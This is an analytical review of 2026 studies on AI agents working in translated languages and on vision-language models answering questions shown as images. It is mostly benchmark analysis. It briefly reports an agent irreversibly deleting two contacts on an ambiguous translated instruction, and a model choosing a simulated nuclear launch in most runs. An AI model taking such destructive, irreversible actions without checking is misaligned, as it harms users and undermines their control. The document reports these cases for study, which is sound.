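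The share for agent failures is probably too high as well. Claude did worse than in English on 1,798 pairs but better on 720, so some of the failures are ordinary variation between runs. The verifier also fails an agent that makes a harmless extra change, such as deleting an event and recreating it correctly. The team counts these as agent failures, although its linguists considered them largely a flaw in the measurement. In another case, the judge rejected a Spanish message for misspelling the name Dupont, though the agent had spelled it correctly.

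### One contact or two

The most serious failure the linguists traced began with the request "Delete my contact from the US". The phone had two US contacts. In all three English runs, Claude inferred from the singular "contact" that the user meant one person, so it deleted neither and asked which one the user meant.

Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and don't have to mark the plural, so the translated phrase could mean one contact or several. Claude took it to mean everyone from the US and irreversibly deleted both people in every run in all three languages. Spanish has articles and plurals, and Claude passed two of its three Spanish runs. In the third, it failed to find one of the contacts.

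The team's table of cases lists this as a translation defect, while the paper's introduction lists the same mechanism as an agent failure. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a careful translator could have added a word meaning "one" and a careful assistant would have checked before deleting two people on an instruction that might have meant one. Other cases are just as hard to classify. In a request for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", the translator translated "titles" with words for job titles or ranks. Claude then searched by job title in Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese and found nothing. In Indonesian, it received a similar mistranslation but worked out what the user meant and passed all three runs.

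### The user's language and the tools' language

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated one part at a time, because translating everything at once doesn't reveal which part causes the trouble. It used tau2-bench, a set of customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, in which a language model plays the customer. It tested three agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

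| Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policies and database | Mean pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 0.62 |
| Translated | English | English | 0.61 |
| English | Translated | English | 0.55 |
| Translated | Translated | Translated | 0.51 |

Performance barely dropped when only the customer's language changed, as when the refund assistant's customer writes in Thai while the shop's software stays in English.

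The fall to 0.55 with translated tool descriptions is less convincing, because that average covers only two of the three agents. In the published tables, Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the three, averaged 0.76 with English descriptions and 0.78 with translated ones. If Kimi is the missing agent, the other two averaged about 0.58 with English descriptions, and their scores fell by about three points instead of seven.

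Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B with the conversation in English but different tools described in different languages. Mean pass@1 fell from 0.68 when all the descriptions were in English to 0.55 when they used five languages, and most of the drop came with the first added language. The two models' main English results average 0.58, so the 0.68 starting score is hard to explain. The real effect of mixing languages may be much smaller than 13 points.

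In the fully translated condition, the simulated customer made serious errors in 23% to 31% of conversations, compared with 21% in English. An audit found that 2,849 of 14,890 items in the shop's translated orders had a different name from the same product in the catalogue. The researchers corrected the mismatched names for later users, but the scores come from the uncorrected version. All three agents had their lowest fully translated scores in the shop.

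### Translated customers and local ones

Even an accurate translation can leave a Japanese-speaking customer with an American name, a home in Denver and prices in dollars. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese version of the same customer service tasks that replaces these details. A customer named Emma Kim becomes Kimura Tsubasa, New York's JFK airport becomes Haneda, and prices are in yen. The tools also accept Japanese values. Specialists reviewed much of the text, and the team repaired tasks that were already faulty in English.

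For comparison, they then applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to Japanese. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify every failed run by whether the agent, the simulated customer or the test itself was at fault. In the shop tasks, faults in the test caused GLM-5.2 to fail 54 of 342 runs in the version that was only translated and 4 in the localised version. For a large Qwen3.5 model, the numbers were 56 and 6.

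The main cause was that the tools' instructions did not match how the tools worked. In one run, the Japanese instructions listed "no longer needed" as a valid reason for cancelling an order. The customer gave that reason in Japanese and the agent passed it on exactly, but the tool accepted only the English phrase. The agent tried again, got the same error and transferred the customer to a human. In another run, a customer gave the name Daiki Johnson in Japanese script. The database held it in Latin letters, so the first search found nothing, and the agent succeeded only after asking about the spelling.

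Localisation also requires changing the tasks. In the English version, an agent can find a customer's name in their email address, but a Japanese customer's email address doesn't show which characters spell the name, so some customers now have to supply it. One task relied on the customer living between two airports, and no equivalent place existed in Japan.

With these repairs, the best models' scores drop much less. The table lists the English score and then the Japanese score for tasks that the team translated and adapted but didn't otherwise alter.

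| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1 → 85.4 | 82.5 → 85.4 | 85.1 → 90.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3 → 91.1 | 82.9 → 80.4 | 98.2 → 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5 → 83.7 | 90.0 → 82.9 | 98.5 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.9 → 52.8 | 72.1 → 35.4 | 80.1 → 50.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Japanese than in English in two of the three settings, while the nine-billion-parameter model lost at least 30 points in all three. Some of the loss comes from the test itself, because the simulated customer often ended the conversation too early when its instructions were in Japanese. Giving the customer English instructions raised GLM-5.2's successes in the shop from 279 to 305 out of 342.

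One translated sentence had a still larger effect on Kimi-K3. It was an instruction to produce output in JSON, a format for structured data. In Japanese, Kimi-K3 often applied the instruction to its replies and sent customers lines of code. When Yano and colleagues removed the instruction from the phone company's tasks, Kimi-K3's Japanese score rose from 67.0 to 84.8, close to its English score of 88.9.

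Many companies serve Japanese customers with software documented in English, so the team also tested the phone company's tasks with the tools' descriptions, accepted values, replies and error messages all in English. An agent could then copy a value from the documentation and the tool would accept it. That was impossible in the failed cancellation, where the documentation was in Japanese and the program required English. With everything about the tools in English, GLM-5.2 lost 0.6 points, Kimi-K3 lost 0.9 and the large Qwen3.5 model gained 2.3. Capable models seem to have little trouble making English tool calls from a Japanese conversation. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 19 points, although its scores varied so much between trials that the size of the loss is uncertain.

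## Whether an agent takes the same steps in another language

An agent can reach the same result through different steps. One run of the refund assistant might look up the order, check the date and issue the refund, while another translates the customer's message first. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research India, compared agents' steps instead of their final results. It covered 2.38 million runs of eight models on equivalent tasks in 41 languages.

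Extra steps take time and money, and a translation step can introduce errors that tests in English would not reveal. Companies also design safeguards around the steps they expect. Suppose the shop limits its assistant to three tool calls per request because English refunds never need more. If the assistant added a translation step for a request in Thai, it would reach the limit before the customer got the refund, and an auditor who had read only English records would have no reason to expect the failure.

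An agent can use more tokens in another language even when its steps stay much the same. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on service tasks such as food delivery. In eight languages with relatively little training data, including Lao and Tamil, the agents used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as in English over a similar number of turns. The fixed instructions and tool descriptions alone took about twice as many tokens in those languages. In shopping tasks that required searching a catalogue, the agents also made 31% to 80% more tool calls.

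### Comparing two lists of tool calls

Mukherjee and colleagues gave every model the same English instructions, followed by a task in one of the languages. The instructions listed five tools, `Search`, `Calc`, `Translate`, `Summarize` and `Finish`, and prohibited answering without them. A program then extracted the tool names in order. The tools never ran, so the experiment measures the plan a model writes down, not how it reacts to their results.

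The similarity of two lists A and B is

S = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

where M is the number of calls in matching stretches and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the lists. If an English run goes `Search`, `Calc`, `Finish` and a Hindi run goes `Translate`, `Search`, `Calc`, `Finish`, three calls match and S is 6/7, or 0.86.

A model may also take different steps when it gets the same English request twice, so the team ran each task twice in each language. Same-language agreement is the average S between the two runs in one language. Cross-language agreement compares the first run in one language with the second run in another. Their ratio is the main measure:

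policy retention = cross-language agreement / same-language agreement

"Policy" here means how a model chooses its steps. A figure of 100% would mean that changing the language makes no more difference than running the request again.

At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next fragment of text (greedy decoding), Google's Gemma-3-27B had a same-language agreement of 0.9060 and a cross-language agreement of 0.6754. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 74.5%, but the published retention is 72.8%.

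The difference arises because the two agreement figures are plain averages over six sets of tasks, while the published ratio pools all the pairs of runs. A set with more languages produces disproportionately many cross-language pairs. For Gemma, the two sets with the most languages also have the lowest agreement, and they supply 49% of the cross-language pairs but only 38% of the same-language pairs, so pooling lowers the ratio a little.

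### Five ways to misread the comparison

Mukherjee and colleagues corrected for five confounds, features of the measurement that can be mistaken for an effect of language. The most basic is the lack of a comparison between runs in the same language. If a model searches in one English run and skips the search in the next, a Thai run without a search doesn't show that language made the difference. Some of this variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes it mainly to the changing load on the server. The load determines how many requests the server processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded.

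The score also depends on the length of the lists. Two lists that share only a final `Finish` score 0.5 if each has two calls, but 0.2 if each has five. The team therefore reweighted the pairs when comparing experimental conditions, so that both conditions had the same mix of lengths.

In a more extreme case, a model that calls no tools in Hindi or Bengali gets a perfect score of 1.0, because the two empty lists of calls are identical. The team left out every pair with an empty list.

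A model's consistency within one language also limits how far its agreement can fall when the language changes. Suppose two models have same-language agreement of 0.90 and 0.60, and each keeps 72% of it in another language. Their agreement falls by 0.25 and 0.17, so the second looks less affected by language only because it was less consistent to begin with. Dividing cross-language agreement by same-language agreement corrects for this.

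Finally, lists for unrelated tasks often look alike because there are only five tools and most lists end in `Finish`. The team measured this by comparing runs on different questions, such as a Hindi run on one and a Bengali run on another, and found an average score of 0.56. The main retention figures include this chance agreement.

The effect of a model's own consistency is clearest when the temperature changes. In this table, the gap is same-language agreement minus cross-language agreement, adjusted for length.

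| Model | Same-language agreement, temperature 0.5 | Gap | Retention | Same-language agreement, temperature 0 | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.64 | 0.110 | 79% | 0.68 | 0.152 | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.107 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.213 | 73% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.75 | 0.092 | 86% | 0.90 | 0.243 | 71% |
| Sarvam-M | 0.63 | 0.035 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.222 | 71% |

Qwen3 had the largest gap between same-language and cross-language agreement at temperature 0.5 but the smallest at 0, and the ranking of models by gap nearly reversed. Average cross-language agreement hardly changed between the two temperatures (0.60 and 0.61). Same-language agreement rose much more for Sarvam-M than for Qwen3 when the temperature was lowered to 0, so Sarvam-M's gap grew about sixfold. A ranking by gap therefore mostly reflects how consistently each model behaves across runs in the same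 language.

Repeating the same steps doesn't necessarily make an agent more accurate. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 85% accurate both at temperature 0, where it took the same sequence of actions each time it answered a question, and at temperature 0.7, where it averaged 1.7 different sequences per question.

### What the 71 to 73% means

Under greedy decoding, each of the four models in the table kept 71% to 73% of its consistency when the language changed, though they differ considerably in size and training, and Sarvam-M specialises in Indian languages. All four are open models from 2025, so the result may not apply to today's strongest agents. The result also depends on the temperature, which most providers set to 1.0 by default (Yagubyan, 2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*).

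The steps also differ between pairs of non-English languages, so an extra `Translate` call in non-English runs is probably not the full explanation. One of the six sets of tasks has no English version, and average retention there was also 72%.

The four models' average retention rates are much closer together than the individual results, which ranged from 61% to 82% across the 24 combinations of model and task set. Differences between models explained 5.7% of the variance in retention. Sorting the 24 results into four equal groups at random would explain 13% on average, so there is no sign that these models differ. However, this is only weak evidence that retention is constant in general.

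The figure also seems to depend on the prompt. When the team asked for at most two actions, at least five, or at least eight, Gemma's retention was 77%, 83% and 81%, and Qwen3's was 81%, 77% and 74%. These differences are larger than those between the four models. All six results are above the 73% both models originally scored. The paper cautions against treating the higher results as an improvement because the new runs used fewer tasks, but its published run counts show the same number of tasks in both experiments.

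Correcting for chance lowers retention about fivefold. If c is the chance score, the corrected ratio is

(cross-language agreement − c) / (same-language agreement − c)

Gemma's average chance score is 0.623, so it kept (0.675 − 0.623) / (0.906 − 0.623), or about 18%. Correcting for chance separately in each set of tasks shows that the four models kept 15% to 18%.

This correction also removes agreement that comes from an agent's habits. If an agent starts nearly every task with `Translate` and ends with `Finish`, that routine counts as chance agreement because it also appears in unrelated tasks. The 71 to 73% includes the routine, while the 15 to 18% measures how well task-specific choices carry over to another language. The routine also matters to an auditor checking that an agent follows a standard procedure, but the lower figure suggests that these agents adapt their plans to a particular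 request quite differently from one language to another.

Smaller models don't fit the pattern. Gemma-3-4B kept 63% and Qwen3-8B kept 80%, but after the chance correction Gemma-3-4B matched the large models at 16% and Qwen3-8B fell to 11%. Qwen3-8B often writes very short lists. On one set of reading questions, its lists for unrelated questions scored almost as high (0.947) as its lists for the same question in two languages (0.950). The team excluded a third small model, Aya-Expanse-8B, because 31% of its runs produced no readable tool call.

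Because the tools never ran, the experiment can't show whether their outputs would make the agents' steps in different languages more similar or less. Caciolai and colleagues used working tools, and their agents chose a different mix of tools in other languages than in English. The difference was several times larger when they compared matching tasks than when they pooled all the calls, because pooling cancelled out opposite changes in different tasks. But they didn't compare English runs with each other, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

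Similar steps also don't guarantee equally good answers. Among models that used the required format, agreement across languages correlated moderately with accuracy (0.38), and the correlation was negative in a quarter of the combinations. Yagubyan found a similarly strong link between consistency and correctness when repeating tasks in English with simulated tools that returned results. Runs were correct 90% of the time where the sequence of tools was most consistent, and 61% where it was less consistent.

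### Translating into English first

Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents often translate a task into English before planning. On non-English tasks, Qwen3-235B's first step was `Translate` 84% of the time, and Sarvam-M's was 43% of the time. The models also wrote their reasoning almost entirely in Latin characters, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil.

The prompt encouraged the models to translate into English. Its instructions were in English, it required the use of tools, and it described `Translate` as a way to "Translate text to English". We can't tell how often the models would have translated without that encouragement. Kuang and colleagues found a related habit when the instructions and tool descriptions were in the user's language. In a sample of 2,000 runs where an agent's visible text switched out of that language, 91% of the switches were to English, often in a short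 remark before a tool call.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether translation affects the other steps by removing the translation tool in one experiment and requiring the agent to use it first in another. The table shows how many of the six task sets had the expected change in cross-language agreement, after adjusting for length.

| Model | Started with `Translate` | Removal lowered agreement | Requirement raised agreement |
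|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Without the length adjustment, removing the tool appeared to raise agreement in all four models because it shortened their lists. With the adjustment, removing the tool had the least effect on Sarvam-M, which had used it least. Models that had translated less often improved on more sets of tasks when they were required to use the tool. The team had predicted this before testing Llama 4 and Sarvam-M, but the size of the gains didn't follow the same order.

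Some of this pattern comes from how the measure works. The lists [`Search`, `Finish`] and [`Calc`, `Finish`] score 0.5. Adding `Translate` to the start of both raises the score to 0.67, although the agent's other choices are no more alike. Adjusting for length doesn't fully solve this, because the required step always matches, however long the lists are. The results show that translation is a large part of what the routes have in common, but they're weaker evidence that translating makes the rest of the plan more similar.

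Mukherjee and colleagues also told Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their reasoning in the language of the task. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, Gemma did so in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. The team concludes that prompting can't stop the models from reasoning in English.

Results from other models suggest that this claim is too broad. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics in eleven languages. The model followed instructions to reason in a requested language 46% of the time. When the researchers began its reasoning with a sentence in that language, it continued in the language 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports high compliance for most of the models it covers. *Building Multilingual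 Bridges* (2026) argues that prompting works only if a model can already sustain long reasoning in the language, which is one likely reason the results differ.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models generally reason better in English than in the question's language, but that translating the question sometimes introduces errors they would otherwise avoid.

Because Gemma and Sarvam-M ignored the instruction, the experiment couldn't show whether the language of reasoning changes an agent's actions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a case where it did. Given the same English scenario, a Claude Sonnet model chose a nuclear launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself also mattered, since the launch rate in English was only 40% without any instruction about how to reason.

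### A failure caused by the required format

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a measured accuracy below 2%. The program that extracted tool calls accepted only the format `Action: ToolName(arguments)`, but GPT-OSS often wrote sentences such as "We will use Translate.", so the program found no tool call in 76% of its runs. Because the tasks were in dozens of languages, readers could easily have mistaken the low score for poor multilingual ability. Before the team removed the empty tool-call lists that these runs produced, GPT-OSS also had the two highest cross-language agreement scores in the study.

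Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised measured accuracy from 1.7% to 44%, and four examples raised it to 45%. Accuracy didn't improve among the answers the program could score. It was 81% without examples and 74% with four, although the 81% comes from only 299 runs.

A more flexible extraction rule would probably have solved only part of the problem, although Mukherjee and colleagues blame the rule. The model named a tool in three-quarters of the failed runs, and a more flexible rule could have recovered those names. But on the tasks with known answers, the model's typical reply was only 31 to 38 characters long, so there was often no answer to recover. The examples seem to have helped by showing the model that it had to write out the whole solution.

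*In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming tests of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The model matched OpenAI's published scores once the harness used the tools and message format from the model's training. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable runs beside every score, and leaving a model out of the ranking if that share exceeds about 20%.

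## The same question as text and as an image

A photographed receipt reaches a model as an image, even if it contains exactly the words the customer would have typed. Three experiments from 2026 gave models the same questions as text and as images to measure how much accuracy they lose with images. The losses ranged from almost nothing to more than half of a model's score.

### How a picture becomes tokens

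A language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token of text. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, needs an extra stage. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes numbers that describe them. A projector then converts these numbers into the form the language model uses for text. If a picture replaces the third token of a sentence, the language model receives

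t₁, t₂, v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, t₄, …, tₙ

where each t is a text token and each v is a visual token from the picture. One picture usually takes up far more tokens than the word it replaces.

A typed token always starts out as the same numbers, but a word in a photograph produces different numbers depending on its font, size and position, and the model must have learned that they all mean the same thing. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, suggest that training can teach a model to match pictures with words without teaching it to reason from pictures as well as it does from text. Structured records, such as those in the knowledge-base tests, are also unfamiliar in form, but they are still text.

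### Whole questions as pictures

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,500 questions from existing tests, giving each question once as text and once as an image of that text. A third of them are knowledge questions with no other image. The rest ask about a photograph or diagram, which the models received both times, so only the form of the question changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

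| Model | Question as text | Question as picture | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.9 | 71.3 | 2.6 | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 | 17% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 52% |

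Neither a model's size nor its skill with text predicts how much accuracy it loses when questions are shown as images. MiMo, with seven billion parameters, answered more of the image questions correctly than GPT-5.2 did. NEO's score fell almost to the 26% expected from random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. About half of Gemini's small net loss came from the 38 questions without answer options, where its correct answers fell from 28 to 19.

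Much of the loss in this test probably comes from text that is hard to read. The pictures use type sizes from 9 to 48 pixels, so the lowercase letters in the smallest type are only about five pixels tall. About a third of the questions use a font that imitates handwriting, and 57% have the smallest type, the handwriting font or both. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 in the smallest type and 9.2 in the handwriting font. In larger type or ordinary fonts it lost almost nothing.

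In a separate test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 when given the questions as text, 68.5 when given them as images in 16-point Arial, and 74.3 as images in 48-point Arial. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.1 with text and between 90.1 and 91.1 with images at every font size from 9 to 48 points.

The loss also depends on the kind of question. Across 18 models, the average loss was 15.2 points on knowledge questions with no other image and 10.5 points on questions about a photograph or diagram. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on questions about what a picture shows, 9.4 on reasoning about a picture and 15.7 on questions that combine a picture with specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that small reading errors grow as the model reasons. A simpler reason may be that a question such as "what style is this painting?" contains few words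 to misread, and most of the evidence is in the painting.

The researchers also used separate text-recognition software to convert the pictures back into text, which they gave to the models instead of the pictures. With the best program, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 52.3 to 56.0, compared with 59.1 from the original text. InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 50.2 to 56.9, compared with 59.3. With Tesseract, an older program, the scores dropped to 33.2 and 35.4, so a poor transcription was much worse than giving the models the pictures. Transcription errors and lost formatting are better explanations for the two to three points still lost with the best program than Liu and colleagues' interpretation that models process pictured text differently, because the models received ordinary text in this condition.

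### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a gas tank, and leaves the rest of the question as text. The 1,516 questions contain an average of 4.6 pictures each.

All 42 models scored lower when the questions were shown as images instead of text. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 4.2 to 47.4 points. The paper gives this range in percent, but the figures are differences between two accuracy scores. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 92.5 to 88.4, a relative loss of about 4.5%, and InternVL2-8B fell from 76.7 to 29.4, a relative loss of 62%.

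Gemini-3-Flash lost the least partly because its text score was low for such a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.6 with pictures, about the same as Gemini-3-Flash scored with text. An older Gemini model had filtered the questions, which also affected the comparison. It kept only those it answered correctly from text, got wrong when the replaced words were deleted, and got right again from captions of the pictures. When the team filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, Gemini-3-Flash lost 7.7 points, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.1 and GPT-5.1 lost 8.5. The nine models in this check stayed in the same order, but the best three were nearly tied. Both filters make the pictures essential to the answer, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for ordinary questions with a few pictures.

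Two controls help identify the cause of the problem. In the first, the team restored the original words and added blank white images, matching the original images in number and size, to test whether the extra visual tokens were responsible. In the second, they replaced each word with an image of the written word, so the model had to read it but didn't have to recognise an object.

| Model | Text | Text plus blank images | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
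|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank images changed the scores by no more than one point, so the length of the input isn't the cause of the drop. Pictures of words lowered the scores of seven of the nine models in these controls by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and most of the loss for those seven appeared only when they had to identify an object. LLaVA-OV-7B and one other weak model lost nearly everything at the reading stage.

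Unclear pictures may cause some of the remaining loss. Two people choosing from four options correctly identified the intended concept in 213 of the pictures 92% and 89% of the time. With more than four pictures per question, many questions probably include one that a person would find unclear, especially in specialist subjects such as virology. The study reports no human score on the full questions, so we don't know how close to the text score anyone could get. On 376 questions, models scored an average of 4.6 points lower with images retrieved from the web than with generated ones, which show the object with less clutter.

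The loss grew from 13.5 points with one picture to around 20 with several, while extra blank images still had almost no effect. The loss was larger in history, law and medicine than in mathematics and physics, probably because the numbers in a calculation usually stayed as text. Weak models had much more trouble with school mathematics problems that have no answer options. On 73 such problems, which averaged 6.2 pictures each, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 32.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.1, or three problems.

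### Reading correctly and still getting it wrong

Lau and colleagues tested whether models fail at problems shown as images because they misread them. They rendered MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, as black text on a white background. Each model solved the problems from the original text, from the image, from its own transcription of the image, and from the text and image together.

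| Model | Original text | Own transcription | Text and image together | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 70.9 |

The method splits the total loss into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

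For Qwen3-VL-8B, the first part is slightly negative and the second is 5.5 points. The model can therefore extract what it needs from the image, but it solves more of the problems once it has them as text. Lau and colleagues call the second part a "reasoning-access gap", meaning the model has the reasoning ability but doesn't fully apply it to images.

They support this with a count of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from the image, sorted by whether it had also transcribed the problem correctly.

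| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 |
| Faulty transcription | 5 | 11 |

Of the 144 wrong answers, 133 (92.36%) came with a correct transcription. This doesn't settle whether misreading contributes to the errors, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly. If reading had nothing to do with its mistakes, we would expect about 97% of them to come with a correct transcription. The model also gets about 122 of the problems wrong when they are given as plain text, so most of the 144 errors have nothing to do with images.

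The 22 or so additional errors are more informative. At its usual error rate with text, the model would get about 118 of the 484 correctly transcribed problems wrong, and about 4 of the other 16. It actually got 133 and 11 wrong. So roughly 15 of the 22 additional errors, or two-thirds, were on problems the model could transcribe. The share would be higher if the misread problems were also harder to solve. This is decent evidence that misreading doesn't explain all the additional errors, but it is much weaker than it appears from the 92% figure.

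The transcription also came from a separate run, in which the only instruction was to copy the text. A model that copies an exponent correctly may still overlook it while solving the problem. When given both the text and the image, all four models scored 1.9 to 7.6 points lower than with text alone. This drop is harder to explain as misreading, because the models had the exact text and didn't need to read the image. The prompt introduced the text as a description of the image, which may have contributed, but something other than legibility seems to be involved.

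Not every additional error is a failure of reasoning either. One problem was to find what power of 4 equals 8. Given the problem as an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly found that the exponent was 3/2, but it got no credit because it gave its final answer as 4 to the power of 3/2. Given the text, it answered 3/2. Lau and colleagues also limited replies to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged almost half that length and varied widely, so some were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

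*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, 2026) offers a rival explanation, based on an analysis of more than 5,000 examples from seven models. Most of the models skipped the working when the question was an image, and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter than when it was text. They made more reading and calculation errors, but their ability to reason was largely intact. Lau and colleagues found almost no difference in length, with Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaging 949 tokens from text and 985 from images.

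The prompts may explain this disagreement, since Lau and colleagues told the models to reason step by step. If so, some of the loss in ordinary use would come from models answering pictured questions without working through them, and a smaller loss would remain when they do. The evidence suggests that legibility alone doesn't explain the gap in performance. It's not yet clear whether the cause is reading errors during problem-solving, weaker reasoning from visual tokens, or both.

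### Transcription and training

For images that contain only text, the simplest remedy is to transcribe the text, then answer from the transcription in a separate step. In the mathematics test, this recovered the whole loss for three of the four models and nearly all of it for the fourth. The refund assistant could do the same with a photographed receipt. Telling a model to describe the image and then solve the problem in one reply was much less reliable. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 39.9 to 52.1 but changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point. Transcription can't help with a photograph of a broken kettle, because the important information isn't written down.

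Hua and colleagues instead trained models on about 117,000 written requests, replacing some of the words with images and leaving the answers unchanged. As a control, they trained another copy on the original text-only requests. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 23.2 points on their test without either kind of training, 26.8 after the text-only training and 16.7 after training with generated images. In a smaller run with InternVL3-8B, the score with images rose from 43.8 to 51.8, while the text score hardly changed. Scores on standard image tests stayed about the same.

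Some of this improvement occurred because the training resembled the test, as it did with the disturbed examples in OpenAgent. When the team trained the Qwen model on pictures of written words instead, its word recognition rose from 90.0% to 92.7%, but its score on questions with pictures of objects didn't improve.

Lau and colleagues propose a training method, TIGER, that renders text-only mathematics problems as images and keeps those the model solves from text but not from the image. This left between 1,586 and 4,043 problems per model. TIGER then trains the model on these images with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used in the OpenAgent experiment. The table compares this with the same training on the problems as text.

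| Model | Average before training | After training on text | After training on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.7 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.3 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |

The averages cover six tests with images, four of which use diagrams and other material that isn't just rendered text. Nearly half of the gain came from practising the problems in either format, since training on text produced it too. The rest, about three points, came from practising on images.

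After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 problems shown as images rose from 70.9 to 82.4, above its original text score of 75.5. The training may have raised the text score as well, so the gap may not have closed. The trained model's replies were also about 10% shorter, so more of them may have fitted within the length limit. Better transcription can't explain the improvement, because wrong answers fell from 133 to 77 on the 484 problems that the model transcribed correctly both before and after training.

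Another experiment transferred only the trained model's internal representations of the images into the untrained model, which raised the untrained model's score from 70.9 to 75.2. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from how the model encodes an image, though the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model's encoding is easier to reason from or simply clearer. Gains on ordinary images were smaller, averaging 0.9 to 2.3 points on four further tests, including charts and household scenes.

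### Newer models and harder questions

The gap has narrowed in several families of models. In the word-replacement test, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points, GPT-4.1 lost 16.4, GPT-5 lost 9.6 and GPT-5.2 lost 8.5. Successive InternVL models of about eight billion parameters lost 47.4, 37.4 and 27.6 points. Qwen models of similar size improved less steadily, losing 22.3, 14.8 and 21.1 points.

Models trained to reason at length lost an average of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B also lost less than the ordinary version, 10.9 points compared with 18.4. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step had no consistent effect. Hua and colleagues estimate that, among open models without reasoning training, ten times as much training computation is associated with a loss only 2.8 points smaller.

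A small loss in one test doesn't mean a small loss in another. GPT-5.1 lost 0.4 points when single words were replaced with pictures of words, while the newer GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points when whole questions were. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those of SEAM, a test that presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs as both text and images. Across eight models, the losses in the two tests were unrelated.

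Lau and colleagues tested the most recent models on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each pair of scores lists the result from text first, then the result from images.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
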